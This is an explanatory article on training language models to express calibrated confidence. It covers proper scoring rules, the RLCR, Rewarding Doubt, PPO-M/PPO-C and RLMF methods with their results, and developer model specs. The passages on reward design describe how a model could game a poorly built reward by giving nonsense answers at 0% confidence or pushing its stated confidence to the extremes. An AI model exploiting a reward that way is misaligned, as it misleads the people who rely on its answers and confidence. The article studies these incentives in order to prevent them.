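A model that abstains when unsure also applies the same confidence threshold to every reader and question. A gardener might act on a diagnosis of curled leaves that is 60% likely to be right, but would want far better odds that a wild mushroom is safe before eating it. If the model states a probability, readers can choose their own thresholds.

Training a model to say how sure it is requires a reward that is highest when the stated probability is the true one. Statisticians call such a formula a proper scoring rule. The best-known example is the Brier score, whose penalty is the squared error (q − c)², where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

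If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what the model states. The term before it is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The table shows an example for an answer with a 40% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
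|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Without the squaring, the penalty would be the distance between q and c. Its average for the same answer would be 0.4 + 0.2q, which is lowest at q = 0. The model would learn to state 0% for any answer that is probably wrong and 100% for any that is probably right.

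The Brier score also avoids a weakness of expected calibration error (ECE). A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.24, and it can lower that score only by stating higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

### Adding the penalty to a correctness reward

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) add the Brier score to the reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In their method, called RLCR, the model reasons about a question, answers it, reasons about how it might be wrong and states a confidence. Its reward is c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1.

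A model that accurately states its chance p of being right gets an average reward of p − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p². The most likely answer therefore gets the highest average reward. If watering causes 60% of curled tomato leaves and heat causes 40%, the model averages 0.36 by answering "watering" with 60% confidence and 0.16 by answering "heat" with 40% confidence.

Without the point for a right answer, the model could score better by giving a nonsense answer. If it blamed the leaves on moonlight and stated 0% confidence, it would receive no penalty, whereas the honest answer about watering receives a penalty of 0.24 on average. The extra point removes this advantage under the Brier score, but not under every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic rule gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With the extra point, the honest answer about watering scores about −0.07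 on average under this rule, and nonsense at 0% confidence still scores 0. Damani and colleagues prove their guarantee for rules whose penalties have a limit, and the logarithmic rule's penalties have none.

They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which normally require facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Then they tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions about trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

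| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

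The RLVR model's accuracy and ECE on HotpotQA add up to 100%, as they would if it reported complete certainty in every answer. Its AUROC, which is no better than chance, is also consistent with that explanation. RLCR cut the calibration error by more than 90% and lowered accuracy by about one point. In models trained on mathematics problems instead, ECE was 0.26 with RLVR and 0.10 with RLCR, and accuracy was nearly the same (72.9% and 72.7%).

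*Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a news article from MIT EECS, says ordinary reinforcement learning makes calibration worse than the base model's. The table supports this only for the six datasets other than HotpotQA, where expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model became more accurate.

The RLVR model was not trained to state its confidence, which makes it a weak baseline. Damani and colleagues therefore also tested it with RLCR's prompt, which includes an instruction to reason about uncertainty. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. The RLCR model without that reasoning had an ECE of 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Leaving out the reasoning also made answers less than half as long.

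RLCR works much less well on questions unlike those used in training, and its ECE on such questions was still 0.21. The model also sometimes expressed high confidence in contradictory answers.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* reports less favorable results. It applied RLCR to a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model and compared their stated confidence with the agreement among eight answers sampled from versions without RLCR training. Averaged over four question sets, RLCR's ECE was only slightly better for Llama (0.163 against 0.173) and Mistral (0.184 against 0.201), and moderately better for Qwen (0.199 against 0.259). Its AUROC was worse for all three. The comparison is uneven because measuring agreement takes eight answers instead of one, but it suggests that an overseer who can sample repeatedly may gain little from RLCR. The paper also found that an RLCR model's stated confidence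 changed when the model gave the same answer in different words.

### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic rule but avoids its incentive to give nonsense answers by separating the answer from the confidence rating. The model first answers the question. The researchers then treat that answer as fixed and reward the model only for the confidence it attaches, a whole number from 0 to 10, so it can't improve its score by changing the answer.

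The logarithmic rule penalizes near-certain wrong answers much more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 90% to 99% increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100% the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, so the researchers cap confidence just below 100%.

Researchers trained an assistant version of Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and also tested it on common-sense and medical questions it had not been trained on.

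| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| MedQA | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63.1%. Before training, the model mostly gave confidence scores of 8 or higher, and afterward it used much more of the scale. On CommonsenseQA, the scores were as poorly calibrated as before, but they separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better.

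A probe trained on the model's activations did about as well on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.019 and an AUROC of 0.817, but its ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.482. Stated confidence therefore seems to carry over to new kinds of question better than a probe does, though neither carries over reliably. The largest model tested had nine billion parameters, so we don't know how well the method works on the much larger assistants that most people use.

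### Repairing the reward model

Both of these methods need questions with known answers. Leng and colleagues, who had traced overconfidence to reward models that favor high confidence scores, designed remedies that need only ordinary preference data.

One remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. (PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF.) The researchers take a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and make two copies of each, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. They then train the reward model to favor the high-confidence copy of the preferred answer and the low-confidence copy of the rejected one.

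Before this training, the reward model chose the confident copy of a rejected answer 94% of the time, and afterward 38%. But it also rewarded justified confidence less often, choosing the confident copy of a preferred answer 64% of the time, down from 97%. It distinguished preferred from rejected answers without confidence scores about as well as before.

The other remedy, PPO-C, keeps the reward model and adjusts its output. The reward model scores the answer with the confidence line removed, giving r, and the final reward is

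r + 2 · (r − r_avg) · (s − 0.5)

where r_avg is a running average of recent rewards and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 2 ends up with 2.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.2 if it stated 10%. An answer that scores 0 ends up with −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%.

This pushes confidence in the right direction but isn't a proper scoring rule. The adjustment is linear in s, so the best choice is always one end of the scale. If an answer has a 40% chance of scoring one point above average and a 60% chance of scoring one point below, the model does best by stating 0%. PPO-M has a similar limitation, since its training pairs contrast only scores of 7 to 10 with scores of 0 to 3. Both methods also tie confidence to the reward model's score, so a popular misconception could receive a high reward and, with it, high confidence.

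The results for Llama 3 8B when it reasoned step by step show a partial improvement. MT-Bench tests conversation and is scored out of 10.

| Version | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.44 | 54.8% | 0.44 | 41.7% | 7.34 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.26 | 73.9% | 0.47 | 41.1% | 8.00 |
| PPO-M | 0.19 | 77.0% | 0.43 | 43.7% | 8.05 |
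| PPO-C | 0.15 | 76.4% | 0.33 | 46.8% | 7.87 |

PPO-C had the lowest calibration error on both tests, but its confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA its AUROC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, down from 0.59 with ordinary RLHF. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested both remedies on TriviaQA and found expected calibration errors of 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as for an assistant with no calibration training.

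Leng and colleagues had better results when they added the same comparisons to DPO. On GSM8K, a Mistral-7B model's ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.19 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72. Some of the improvement came from the additional data, since ordinary DPO on the same answers lowered ECE to 0.35. Their method improved a model that had already been through DPO, whereas Huang and colleagues' remedy, capping DPO's reward margins, mostly limited further damage from overtraining.

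### From a number to a hedge

People rarely talk in percentages. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an assistant that says it is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model to attach a numerical confidence to each sentence. A second model then rewrites the answer with hedges that match the numbers.

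They chose this split partly because of mode collapse. A model that learned to hedge by reinforcement learning might use the same phrase every time, and the usual measures wouldn't penalize it. The rewriting step can also tailor its output to different readers, such as a doctor or a child, without new training.

The training here aims for "faithful" calibration, which means the model's stated confidence should match how consistently it makes the same claim when asked the question repeatedly, whether or not the claim is true. The reward combines this match with accuracy, ordinary calibration and correct formatting, without any rater comparing answers.

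The new part, RLMF, has the model predict how well its confidence scores will match. Suppose three of four sentences have a matching score, making the true figure 0.75, and the model predicted 0.5. Its self-assessment then scores 1 − (0.5 − 0.75)², or about 0.94. When an answer's confidence scores match better than average for that question, training multiplies this advantage by one plus the self-assessment score, here 1.94. Answers with below-average matches get no such boost. Training therefore most strongly reinforces answers whose confidence scores matched well and for which the model predicted the match accurately.

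The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 on 2,000 questions about little-known facts, then tested them on ten sets of questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Llama's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help them. Without the self-assessment, Qwen3-8B reached only 0.51, while Llama still reached 0.77. Rewriting the models' numerical confidence as hedges left the scores almost unchanged, at 0.82 and 0.83.

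Human annotators also compared the rewritten answers with those from an earlier method that used fixed hedging templates. They preferred the rewritten answers in 95% to 98% of cases for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context.

Faithfulness has a weakness when a model's answers have lost their variety. Huang and colleagues found that when assistants were confidently wrong, they usually repeated the same wrong answer. Such a model would be perfectly faithful if it wrote "definitely" before the mistake. The accuracy and calibration terms in the reward only partly correct this. After RLMF, the Brier score for Llama's sampled confidence was 0.26, better than the original 0.33 but worse than the 0.20 it reached without the self-assessment.

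### Written principles

Developers also write down how they want their models to express doubt. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". It treats deliberately vague answers, given to placate people or avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. On paper, this rules out the vagueness that reward models tend to score highly.

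OpenAI gives expressing uncertainty a lower rank. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline-level rule in the February 2025 edition and "Do not lie" as a user-level rule. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user must explicitly override a user-level default, but the model may infer from context that it should override a guideline-level one. A user who only wanted brisk answers might therefore get fewer hedges without having asked the model to drop them.

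There is little evidence on whether such principles make a model's hedges more accurate. In its 2026 article, OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and lists calibrated uncertainty among the behaviors that often need their own training techniques. It also reports that compliance has improved from one model to the next, partly because the older models were tested against rules written after their release. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the new test scenarios that produced these results, and OpenAI's chart groups the results by section of the Spec. A model could comply in every scenario about uncertainty and still hedge in the wrong places in ordinary use. Checking for that requires many questions with known answers.

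Outside audits have a similar problem. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules, mainly by having a model from the same developer grade the replies. Model judges often mark down correct answers for hedging, so they may be bad at grading this rule in particular. Calibration figures would be more direct evidence, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the developers' reports they reviewed.

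### Beyond questions with an answer key

All the training methods here were tested mainly on questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong. Advice, summaries and essays are harder to mark. A page about tomato care might contain thirty claims, some true, some debatable and some true only in wet climates, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that how to define confidence and correctness for such text is an open problem. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest replacing the known correct answers with a model judge or a reward model trained on human preferences. That would extend their method to open-ended answers, but the stated confidence would then predict the judge's approval and inherit the judge's biases.

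A well-calibrated model may also please people less. If raters or reward models give lower scores to hedges like "it's probably uneven watering", a round of preference optimization after calibration training could remove them again. The RLCR, *Rewarding Doubt* and RLMF experiments did not include such a round. Leng and colleagues' conversation scores are encouraging, since PPO-M matched ordinary RLHF on MT-Bench. But at most a quarter of their training prompts asked for a confidence score, and the model gave it on a separate line, so their result doesn't show that people would be as happy with doubts expressed within ordinary answers.

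None of these four projects measured what people decide when they use the trained model. Leng's, Damani's and Bani-Harouni's teams compared confidence with correctness, and Liu's annotators judged the wording. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues come closer. Well-matched wording helped their readers judge how reliable an answer was, though it did not help them answer more questions correctly. But the researchers selected the well-matched cases, while a trained model has to get the match right itself for any question a user asks.
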